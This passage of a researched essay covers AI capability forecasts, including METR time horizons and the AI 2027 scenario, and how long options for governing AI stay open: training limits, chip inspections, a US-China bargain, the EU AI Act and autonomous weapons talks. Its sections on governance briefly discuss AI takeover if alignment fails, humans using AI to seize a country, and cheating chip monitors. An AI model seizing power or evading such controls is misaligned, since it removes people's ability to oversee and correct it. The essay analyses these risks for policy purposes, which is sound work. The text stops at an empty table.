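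Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. GPT-4 managed tasks of about four minutes in 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, managed tasks of about 12 hours.

That last number is much less certain than it looks. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, but Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones in the set. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set had few very long tasks, and that for many of those METR had only guessed how long people would take. In May 2026 METR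 added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

If AI's time horizon doubles every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it will reach tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, in the summer of 2028. Starting from 66 hours moves that date to late 2027, and starting from 5 hours moves it to the end of 2028. If the horizon starts at 12 hours but goes back to doubling every seven months, the date is mid-2030. Measurement noise at the top of the scale therefore shifts the date by a bit more than a year, and uncertainty about the doubling time shifts it by about two.

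In November 2026 METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) that include much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. In January 2026 Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this was far too low and guessed over 100 hours. If the second-hand figure of a working week is right, it is above her first estimate and well below her second, although the two sets of tasks are not quite comparable.

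### Does the trend describe real work?

METR's original tasks have clear goals, and a computer can score the results. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes the tasks so contrived that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He also objects that the sample of people METR timed on the tasks was small and unrepresentative. METR largely concedes the point about realism and reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, so its new measurements include work that calls for judgment. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

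OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's own researchers without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Progress was fast enough that by October agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves a model to users. These results are far below METR's. Agents complete about half of METR's week-long tasks but only about half of OpenAI's three-hour ones, a roughly thirteenfold difference in task length.

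The length of the delay depends on whether the gap is stable. A constant gap of thirteen to one is just under four doublings, which would set the forecasts back by 15 months at the present pace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that the gap is widening. He compares the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time with extrapolations of METR's chart, and finds that the actual length grew much more slowly from June to October. The 80% level is the more relevant one for an employer who wants to hand work over and stop checking it. However, the comparison covers only four months at one company, and researchers tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate.

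### The forecast of 2027

Those who expect the earliest dates rely on a feedback loop. If AI systems work on improving AI, the improved systems do that work faster, and the result may be an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI itself. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, popularised this idea in the scenario *AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

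The group has changed its dates repeatedly, in both directions.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the scenario | Early 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo's own median) | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo's own median) | End of 2028 |
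| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (all the forecasters) | 2027 |

The December dates come from Isshiki's Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would prefer AI alone to a team of the best human researchers without AI.

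Some of the movement in these forecasts comes from judgments that no measurement settles. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the task horizon an automated coder needs, at 80% success, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to track how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and extrapolate from that.

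Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 after METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. The METR researchers concluded that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The group calculates that this is five months ahead of its original scenario. All of its forecasters now expect a superhuman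 AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outsiders can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic redacted it as commercially sensitive. Another figure in the report suggests caution. Anthropic staff who use its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If this were even roughly true of the whole company, progress would probably be much more than twice as fast. Either people overestimate the help they get, or something that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run, is holding the work back.

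A separate METR experiment found much smaller effects. METR gave six models a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend about $2,500 for each one-percent gain, while the two best models achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. The budget above which people were more cost-effective was at most $3,300. The six models did not include the most capable ones of late 2026.

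Even people who share the group's fears disagree with the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. The dispute is largely about when AI will have the judgment to choose which ideas are worth testing. A company that automates coding but still needs people to make those choices has a very productive staff, but it hasn't fully automated AI research. METR's finding that AI-designed evaluations were useless suggests that research still needed human judgment in November 2026. Nobody has measured AI's judgment for long enough to predict when that will change.

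### Robots move more slowly

AI progresses at a different pace in physical work than in software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to other fields and found that the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about every twenty months. A car that drives badly can kill someone, and its makers can't run a million attempts overnight on real roads as they can with code.

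The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, more than half of them in China. Annual installations had been above half a million since 2021, with no clear upward trend. About 4.7 million robots were at work in factories by the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the stock would double every eight years.

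These are mostly arms that stay in one place and repeat set movements. Investors hope that humanoid robots will do general work instead, because they could use tools and buildings designed for people. In November 2025, the American company Figure gave one of the more detailed accounts of a humanoid deployment. Over eleven months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, its robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into welding fixtures. They worked on a real production line but did only one narrow job, and the account came from the robots' manufacturer. The forearm, which holds much of the machinery for moving the hand, failed most often.

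Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, thinks hands are the main obstacle. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that companies are training robots on the wrong data. They film people doing chores and expect the robot to learn the movements. But people rely heavily on the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in each hand. In an experiment Brooks describes, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match. Speech and image recognition advanced quickly because engineers had spent decades learning how to capture sound and pictures. There is no comparable tradition for touch, so in his view nobody has yet collected the data a robot would need to learn dexterity.

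Brooks also thinks walking humanoids are dangerous to stand near. A robot scaled to twice the height weighs about eight times as much and needs correspondingly more energy to stay upright. When it falls, it can release that energy into a bystander. He expects the successful "humanoids" of the 2040s will mostly have wheels and grippers and won't look human.

He has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots. His argument about touch doesn't depend on this interest, but it shows only that present methods lack something. Better sensors may supply it, or robots may need less dexterity than people once factories are rearranged around them. His forecast would also be less reliable if AI took over most robotics research, because decades of human engineering would then be a poor guide to how long the remaining problems take.

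### Could robots build the robots?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that kind of acceleration. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Each year, the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown about 4.5-fold, better algorithms have made each unit of it go about three times as far, and improvements after training have added perhaps another factor of three. On these figures, the total amount of thinking done by AI grows hundreds of times faster than the human total. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does a tiny share of the work, but once AI's share rivals that of people, the total grows at nearly AI's rate. They think a century's worth of technological progress could then follow in less than ten years.

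The next step would be an industrial explosion, in which AI-led research produces robots that can do nearly all physical work, including building factories that make more robots. In today's economy, there are soon too few people to operate extra machines. Under a standard production function in which machines account for 35% of output, doubling the machines but not the workforce raises output by only 27%. If robots also supply the labour, doubling both doubles output, and the extra output can be used to double them again. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), estimate that such a system could reproduce itself about once a year with current physical technology. They think growth could begin earlier, with AI directing human workers minute by minute.

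Runaway growth would require machines to replace almost all human labour. If people still had to do 5% of the work for each unit of output, production could grow about twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran out of workers. That would transform the economy but fall well short of an "explosion". Tasks that need the sense of touch Brooks says robots lack could easily make up 5% of the work in a factory.

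Materials and energy are further limits. A robot contains chips, bearings, magnets and copper, so a system that reproduces itself needs mines, refineries and chip plants as well as assembly lines. A new copper mine commonly takes more than a decade to open. Energy is a less immediate limit. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts and the Earth intercepts about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, so energy use could double 13 times before reaching that amount. At one doubling a year, that would take 13 years.

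Much of the decade it takes to open a mine goes on permits, lawsuits and negotiations with the people who live nearby, although advocates can reply that expensive labour and a shortage of engineers also add to the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that human institutions would not speed up along with technology. They mention that US regulators met to consider a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, partly because the law requires 15 days' notice of a meeting. They present this slowness as a danger, because officials would have to make momentous decisions too quickly. It would also slow an industrial explosion, except in a country whose government set the procedures aside. An explosion may therefore be more likely under a government that faces a military rival or has few checks on its power.

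### AI as normal technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the most developed case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will set the speed at which AI changes society. They still consider AI important, and their comparisons include electricity and the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve within months. Products take longer, because a model that usually gives the right answer may still be too unreliable for a hospital or a bank. Adoption is slowest. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they rearranged the whole factory around small motors and retrained their workers.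 Sarma and colleagues put the lag between adoption and higher productivity across manufacturing at two to four decades. Where mistakes can kill people, regulators and customers slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a widely used tool for predicting sepsis that did far worse in hospitals than its developer had claimed.

Their preferred policy is resilience. Nobody can foresee every misuse of a general technology, so they would rather strengthen society's ability to absorb and repair harm, for instance by requiring companies to report incidents and by improving the defences of the computer systems that attackers target. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few licensed developers, which they argue would create single points of failure and concentrate the power that worries people. If they are right about speed, governments will see most harms develop in time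 to correct them and will have longer to decide than the talk of 2027 suggests, even if laws take years to write.

Much of the evidence from 2026 fits their account. OpenAI's agents do far worse on the company's own research than on tidy benchmarks, and the models METR tested failed at work that needs judgment. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that those failures did not surprise him. The growth of industrial robotics also looks entirely normal.

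The doubling of Anthropic's pace, if it is real, fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well, and so does the speed of adoption in some places. By October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AI companies are the most favourable setting for adoption. Their staff know the technology, their product is software, and no patient dies if an experiment fails. This is true, but it exposes a gap in the argument, because an intelligence explosion would not require hospitals, schools or steelworks to adopt AI. It would need adoption in perhaps half a dozen companies, where the usual obstacles are weakest.

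Narayanan and Kapoor would say that even a vastly better model has to learn how a particular hospital works by being used there, at a pace its staff accept. This argument is persuasive for most of the economy but less so for hacking or designing a weapon, where a malicious user doesn't have to wait for anyone's acceptance. The normal-technology view is therefore a better guide to when AI will change ordinary jobs than to when it could first do great damage.

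### What the record of past forecasts proves

Even experts can be too optimistic about how quickly AI will advance. In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 no machine could clean a hotel room.

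In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the forecast, regardless of when the forecast was made, and experts' forecasts looked much like those of amateurs. Predicting it in about twenty years is convenient for forecasters because that is near enough to justify a research grant and far enough away that few people will remember the forecast if it proves wrong.

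This is good evidence that forecasters before about 2012 knew very little about when AGI would come, but not that AGI is far away. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, Simon would still have been wrong, and so would nearly everyone else in the sample who gave a date before then. The sample would contain a long run of premature forecasts whether AGI is near or far. The sample is also small, as Sarma and colleagues note, and it mixes careful estimates with casual remarks.

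Recent forecasts also depart from the old pattern of predicting AGI "in twenty years" no matter when the forecast is made. The Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to about six now. The researchers in Grace's surveys cut their estimate from 38 years in 2022 to 24 in 2023. Forecasters may have overreacted to ChatGPT and its successors.

In the past few years, the embarrassing errors have often been underestimates of AI progress. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 looked too low within two months. Mowshowitz recounts that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR reported. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten, whose author volunteers for Kokotajlo's project, considers it largely correct, although it predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Yet in under two years,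 Kokotajlo's group moved its forecast for superintelligence from 2028 to 2034 and then brought its milestones forward again. Because the errors have been this large in both directions, a good plan has to work whether or not AGI arrives in 2027.

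## Which ways of governing AI close first, and how early must work on them begin?

Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, and some people who expect superintelligence would leave most of the planning to the AI itself. They think that only alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them, needs work beforehand. They argue that no other preparation will matter if alignment fails, because the AI will take over, and that an aligned superintelligence can work out how to prevent bioweapons or divide up the asteroids better than any committee could today.

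In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI soon makes drug discovery much faster, a chemist who screens compounds by hand today will make a difference only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, because they expect both to come late in an intelligence explosion. They would still like a few people to become experts in these technologies, since either could affect other problems.

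MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems will arrive before AI can help with them, and that some solutions will no longer be available by the time it can. For example, a president or the head of an AI company could use moderately capable AI to seize a country. A superintelligence built later would then belong to the usurper, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. They expect this danger earlier than a takeover by AI alone, because an AI starting with no power would have to be more capable than one helping people who already have it. The example also shows that the all-or-nothing view is ambiguous about what counts as successful alignment, since an AI that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with its owner but would not save anybody else.

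People can sometimes postpone dealing with a problem. For example, countries could agree not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System until a superintelligence has helped them think about who should own other stars. Even this agreement would have a deadline, because they would have to reach it before anyone launched a probe.

### Precedents and slow institutions

Rules that governments make while little is at stake may still apply when the stakes are high. Governments are now deciding what they consider acceptable in autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think these decisions could affect how far countries build up drone armies. They also expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years.

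That record is less encouraging than it looks, because so far nobody has had much to gain by breaking the treaty's ban on countries claiming territory in space. Even if a precedent remained formally in force, a mining company or an army could ignore it as soon as it had a strong reason to. MacAskill and Moorhouse have the more modest hope that if grabbing resources in space clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to step in while they were still strong enough to stop it.

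Time lags are another reason to start early. A superintelligence might draft a treaty in a second, but ministers would still have to read it, negotiate it and get it through their parliaments. Officials also need time to learn enough to judge the advice they receive. Many of the people in charge when superintelligence arrives will have taken office years before. A US president who wins in November 2028 will normally serve until January 2033, so the 2028 election is when voters can choose who will be president if superintelligence arrives in 2031.

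AI researchers have some power because their employers still need them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers could collectively refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They would lose most of this influence once AI could do their jobs. It is unusually clear what would close this option, though nobody can say when that would happen.

### A bargain that depends on not knowing who will win

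MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China could both accept an agreement, made before either has superintelligence, that whichever gets there first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They reason that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of it. The agreement has to come before one country wins, because the winner would no longer have a reason to share.

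The guaranteed share is better only if each extra unit of resources matters less to a country than the one before. If twice as much is always twice as good, a guaranteed 20% and a 20% chance of everything are worth the same. If, for example, the value of a share is its square root, a guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2 × √1, or 0.2. A country with these preferences would exchange its 20% chance for a guaranteed share of as little as 4%, since √0.04 is also 0.2.

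The same reasoning shows how long such a bargain remains possible. If one country has a probability *p* of winning, it will accept any guaranteed share above *p*², and its rival will accept any share above (1 − *p*)². The room for a deal is therefore 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader accepts | Smallest share the rival accepts | Room for a deal |
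|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 1.98% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On these assumptions, the opportunity to bargain shrinks gradually as one of the two countries becomes more likely to win. At odds of 80 to 20 they still have plenty to bargain over, but at 99 to 1 the leader would give up hardly anything.

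Some governments don't have such preferences. A ruler who wants the whole world to live by one creed may think that a fifth of the world is worth only a fifth as much, or less. A government may also fear that a rival with the other 80% could take its 20% at any time. But a race might end in a war or in an AI that neither side controls. If the chance of that is 10% and the two sides are otherwise evenly matched, each has only a 45% chance of winning, so both can gain from a deal even if neither minds risk.

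The bargain is harder to keep than to make, because the winner's reasons for signing disappear when it wins, and by then it may be too strong to punish. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it is very hard to make such promises credible, and they hope that AI itself can help. But AI good enough to police the agreement may not exist until one side is well ahead and has lost interest in it. Two governments may therefore be most willing to make the agreement before they have a way to enforce it.

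A bargain within one country looks easier to keep. MacAskill and Moorhouse think virtually everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government, and the country already has courts and elections to enforce such a rule. They expect this agreement to weaken as it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI.

### Losing the ability to stop

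In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether the major governments would still be able to restrain AI if they one day decided that further development was too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to AI development.

Barnett considers a method in which governments would forbid training runs above a certain amount of computing power and gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and let rival countries check all of this. The method focuses on training because the use of a finished model is much harder to control. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but the model can then run on a few. The weights (the numbers that make up a model) take up about a terabyte for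 the best openly available models, so they fit on a portable disk. Training normally leaves copies on many machines, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

Barnett sorts fifteen developments that could defeat this method into four groups and judges how hard each would be to reverse. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause large-scale harm, could substantially help to build another model that would, or could be modified to do either.

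| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Cheating the monitors | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
| Limits on training | | Training across many small sites; failure of research restrictions | Better algorithms; new methods, including running a finished model for longer |
| Dangerous models | | | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that runs without people |
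| Politics | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; lack of enforcement | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | |

The changes Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse mostly involve knowledge and copied files. Governments can seize chips or change their minds about inspections, but they cannot recall a file that thousands have downloaded or make people forget a better algorithm. Yet the refusal of inspections, which he calls reversible, is a main reason no inspection system could start now. He thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such intrusive checks today, but he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust.

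The labels are Barnett's judgements, and he gives no measure for them. A development can also be irreversible without being fatal. Better algorithms make a limit on training harder to enforce, but only gradually. Nobody can withdraw a model that helps hackers once it is released, but software companies can repair the weaknesses it finds, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

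Other ways of governing AI hardly depend on these developments. Barnett says his analysis is less useful to governments that rely mainly on legal liability or on reports from AI companies, because these governments accept a lower level of safety. A parliament could make robot manufacturers pay for injuries about as easily in 2045 as in 2027, unless the industry had become too powerful, and the parliament would have more cases to learn from by then. Options that depend on scarcity are likely to close first. A limit on training is practical while few factories can make the chips, few companies can train a leading model, and no catastrophically dangerous model is in circulation.

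### How fast would a limit on training wear away?

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. The estimates Barnett collects range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction per year. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, the time it takes to fall 100-fold is

*t* = log 100 / log *r*

If the computing needed to train a model falls 3-fold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train would take 1,000 after about 4.2 years, with training lasting the same number of weeks. At 60-fold a year, that drop would take about 1.1 years. A single chip would be enough after 10.5 years at the slower rate and 2.8 years at the faster one.

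Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research for restraint to last more than a few months. That fits the fast estimate better than the slow one. In three months the requirement would fall by 64% at the fast rate but only 24% at the slow rate. A government could offset the 24% fall by setting the limit a little lower.

Both calculations assume that progress continues at its past rate. A limit on training might slow it, because researchers test many of their ideas in large experiments. The limit would still cover the most ambitious training runs, as long as these kept needing more computing power, but models with abilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier would fall below it. Whether this matters depends on how dangerous those abilities are, which depends in turn on how early governments imposed the limit.

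### Would anyone notice a point of no return?

Barnett argues that governments cannot count on a reliable warning before a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to measure whether it could set off dangerous progress by itself.

His claim is more convincing for models than for chips. A company learns what a new model can do by testing it, and by then the model exists and someone may have copied it. Measurements can also come late. METR reported the speed-up at Anthropic many months after it began. Chips are easier to track because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. By counting chips and factories, officials can see whether delay is making a limit harder to enforce, though they won't find a sharp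 threshold.

Governments can also choose a threshold themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on what marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. This threshold would be somewhat arbitrary and would depend on companies reporting honestly how they work. But officials would at least have agreed on what counts as an emergency before one began.

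If nobody can recognise a point of no return, nobody can be sure whether it is near, far off or already past. Barnett's claim that the window is closing therefore has to rest on trends. He cites the spread of chips through smuggling and ordinary sales, published research on training across many sites, and the race to automate AI research. Other groups have documented several of these trends, and his institute's support for a halt is no reason to dismiss them. But that support may affect what he counts as a loss. He examines in detail what would make a halt harder but says much less about its downsides. People who fear that worldwide inspection of computing would give governments too much power may be less sorry to lose the option of a halt.

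### How long does it take to make a rule?

Even if governments knew when a way of governing AI would close, they would need to know how long their own work takes. The European Union's AI Act is a well-documented example. It sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* and EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD* give the dates up to the Council's approval, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, gives the later ones.

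| Date | Step | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the act | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council, which represents national governments, agrees its position | 1.6 |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament votes for its amendments | 2.1 |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament passes the act | 2.9 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it | 3.1 |
| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force | 3.3 |
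| 2 August 2026 | Original general starting date, including for high-risk uses | 5.3 |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 6.6 |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 7.3 |

Passing the law took only about half of the time between the proposal and December 2027. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards were late and member countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. In May 2023, the Commission had asked two standards bodies to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). The technology also changed while the law was in progress, as ChatGPT came out six days before the Council agreed its position.

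Even in December 2027, the duties won't cover every high-risk system on sale. A company that has sold one unit of a system before that date can keep selling the same model without new obligations as long as the design doesn't change. The European Union has also moved machinery, which includes most industrial robots, out of the act's direct requirements. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

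Amending the law to postpone the high-risk duties took about eight months, compared with more than three years to create it. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. The amending regulation also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

The Montreal Protocol, which limited the chlorofluorocarbons that damage the ozone layer, is a standard example of a fast treaty. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Ozone Timeline*, countries adopted it on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989.

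When the work began is less clear. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) records that the expert group that prepared the protocol first met on 1 December 1986. Counting from that meeting gives a lead time of two years and one month. But UNEP's *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985) lists a resolution on a CFC protocol that governments passed on 22 March 1985, when they adopted a general convention on the ozone layer in Vienna. Counting from that resolution gives three years and nine months. UNEP's *Report of the Working Group* (1984) shows experts working on a draft as early as October 1984, which adds five months. Counting from 1974, when the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs were harming the ozone layer, gives more than fourteen years.

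A treaty limiting AI training could well take longer than the treaty on CFCs did. CFCs were useful in refrigerators and spray cans, but no government expected them to decide a war, whereas some may expect that of AI.

### The latest date to start

The latest date to start work on a policy is the date its window closes minus the lead time. Suppose a limit on training must be in force before the computing power needed for some dangerous ability falls to a hundredth of its level at the start of 2027. A hundredth is an illustrative figure, since nobody knows the real threshold. The table shows the latest starting date for three rates of algorithmic progress and three lead times.

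| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Closing date | Lead time 2.1 years (Montreal, from the expert group's first meeting) | Lead time 3.8 years (Montreal, from the Vienna resolution) | Lead time 6.6 years (EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | March 2031 | February 2029 | June 2027 | July 2024 |
| 10-fold | January 2029 | December 2026 | March 2025 | May 2022 |
| 60-fold | February 2028 | January 2026 | May 2024 | July 2021 |

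The starting dates span more than seven years. Going from the slowest algorithmic progress to the fastest makes the starting date about three years earlier, while going from the shortest lead time to the longest makes it four and a half years earlier. In this example, how quickly governments can act matters more than how quickly algorithms improve. The dates also depend on the choice of threshold. If a limit would still work after a thousandfold fall, the dates in the top row would be about two years later, and those in the bottom row about seven months later.

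For an option that closes when AGI arrives, the closing date is the larger uncertainty. Forecasts of AGI and similar milestones run from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond. If a US–Chinese bargain takes four years to negotiate and must be in force when AGI arrives, the two governments should have started in 2023 for an arrival in 2027, but can wait until the 2040s for an arrival in mid-century.

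Work that starts late can still be useful, because these options mostly become harder to carry out before they become impossible. Governments can also change both the closing date and the lead time. Slowing the spread of chips delays the closing date, which is the purpose of several measures Barnett recommends. Drafting rules and training inspectors in advance shortens the lead time.

A modest first agreement can shorten it further. The Montreal Protocol originally required only a 50% cut in five major ozone-depleting substances from 1986 levels, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. Its members could then tighten it comparatively quickly. Adjustments they agreed in 1990 entered into force in 1991, and a formal amendment from the same meeting followed in 1992. The EU's postponement went through about as fast, so being easy to change may also make a rule easy to weaken.

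## What became of earlier deadlines for regulating robots?

Most of the dates in this debate are still in the future, so nobody can check them yet, but there are two older cases involving robots. A 2015 open letter said that weapons able to choose and attack their own targets were feasible within "years, not decades". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, later called for a binding treaty on them by 2026. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked for laws on the questions that robots could foreseeably raise over the next 10 to 15 years.

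### Thirteen years of talks about weapons

Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a drone is not an autonomous weapon if a remote operator makes all the targeting decisions, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

Governments have discussed these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries. The members add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict, and a protocol binds only the countries that join it. In 1995 they adopted one against blinding lasers, a standard example of banning a weapon before anyone had used it.

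The talks on autonomous weapons began before the open letter. In 2013 the members told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, and experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. An official group of governmental experts then took over. By 2019 the members had accepted some general principles, including that people remain responsible for the use of these weapons at all times.

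At the review conference of December 2021, the member countries reaffirmed those principles and sent the subject back to the experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that Russia didn't want to commit itself in advance and that the United States preferred a non-binding text. The Swiss ambassador warned that technology might advance faster than the discussions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the Convention a dead end and wanted willing countries to make a treaty elsewhere.

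The Convention works by consensus, so one member can block a decision. In 2023, supporters of a treaty took the issue to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each draft before the full Assembly does. The figures below come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Those for 2026 come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

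| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
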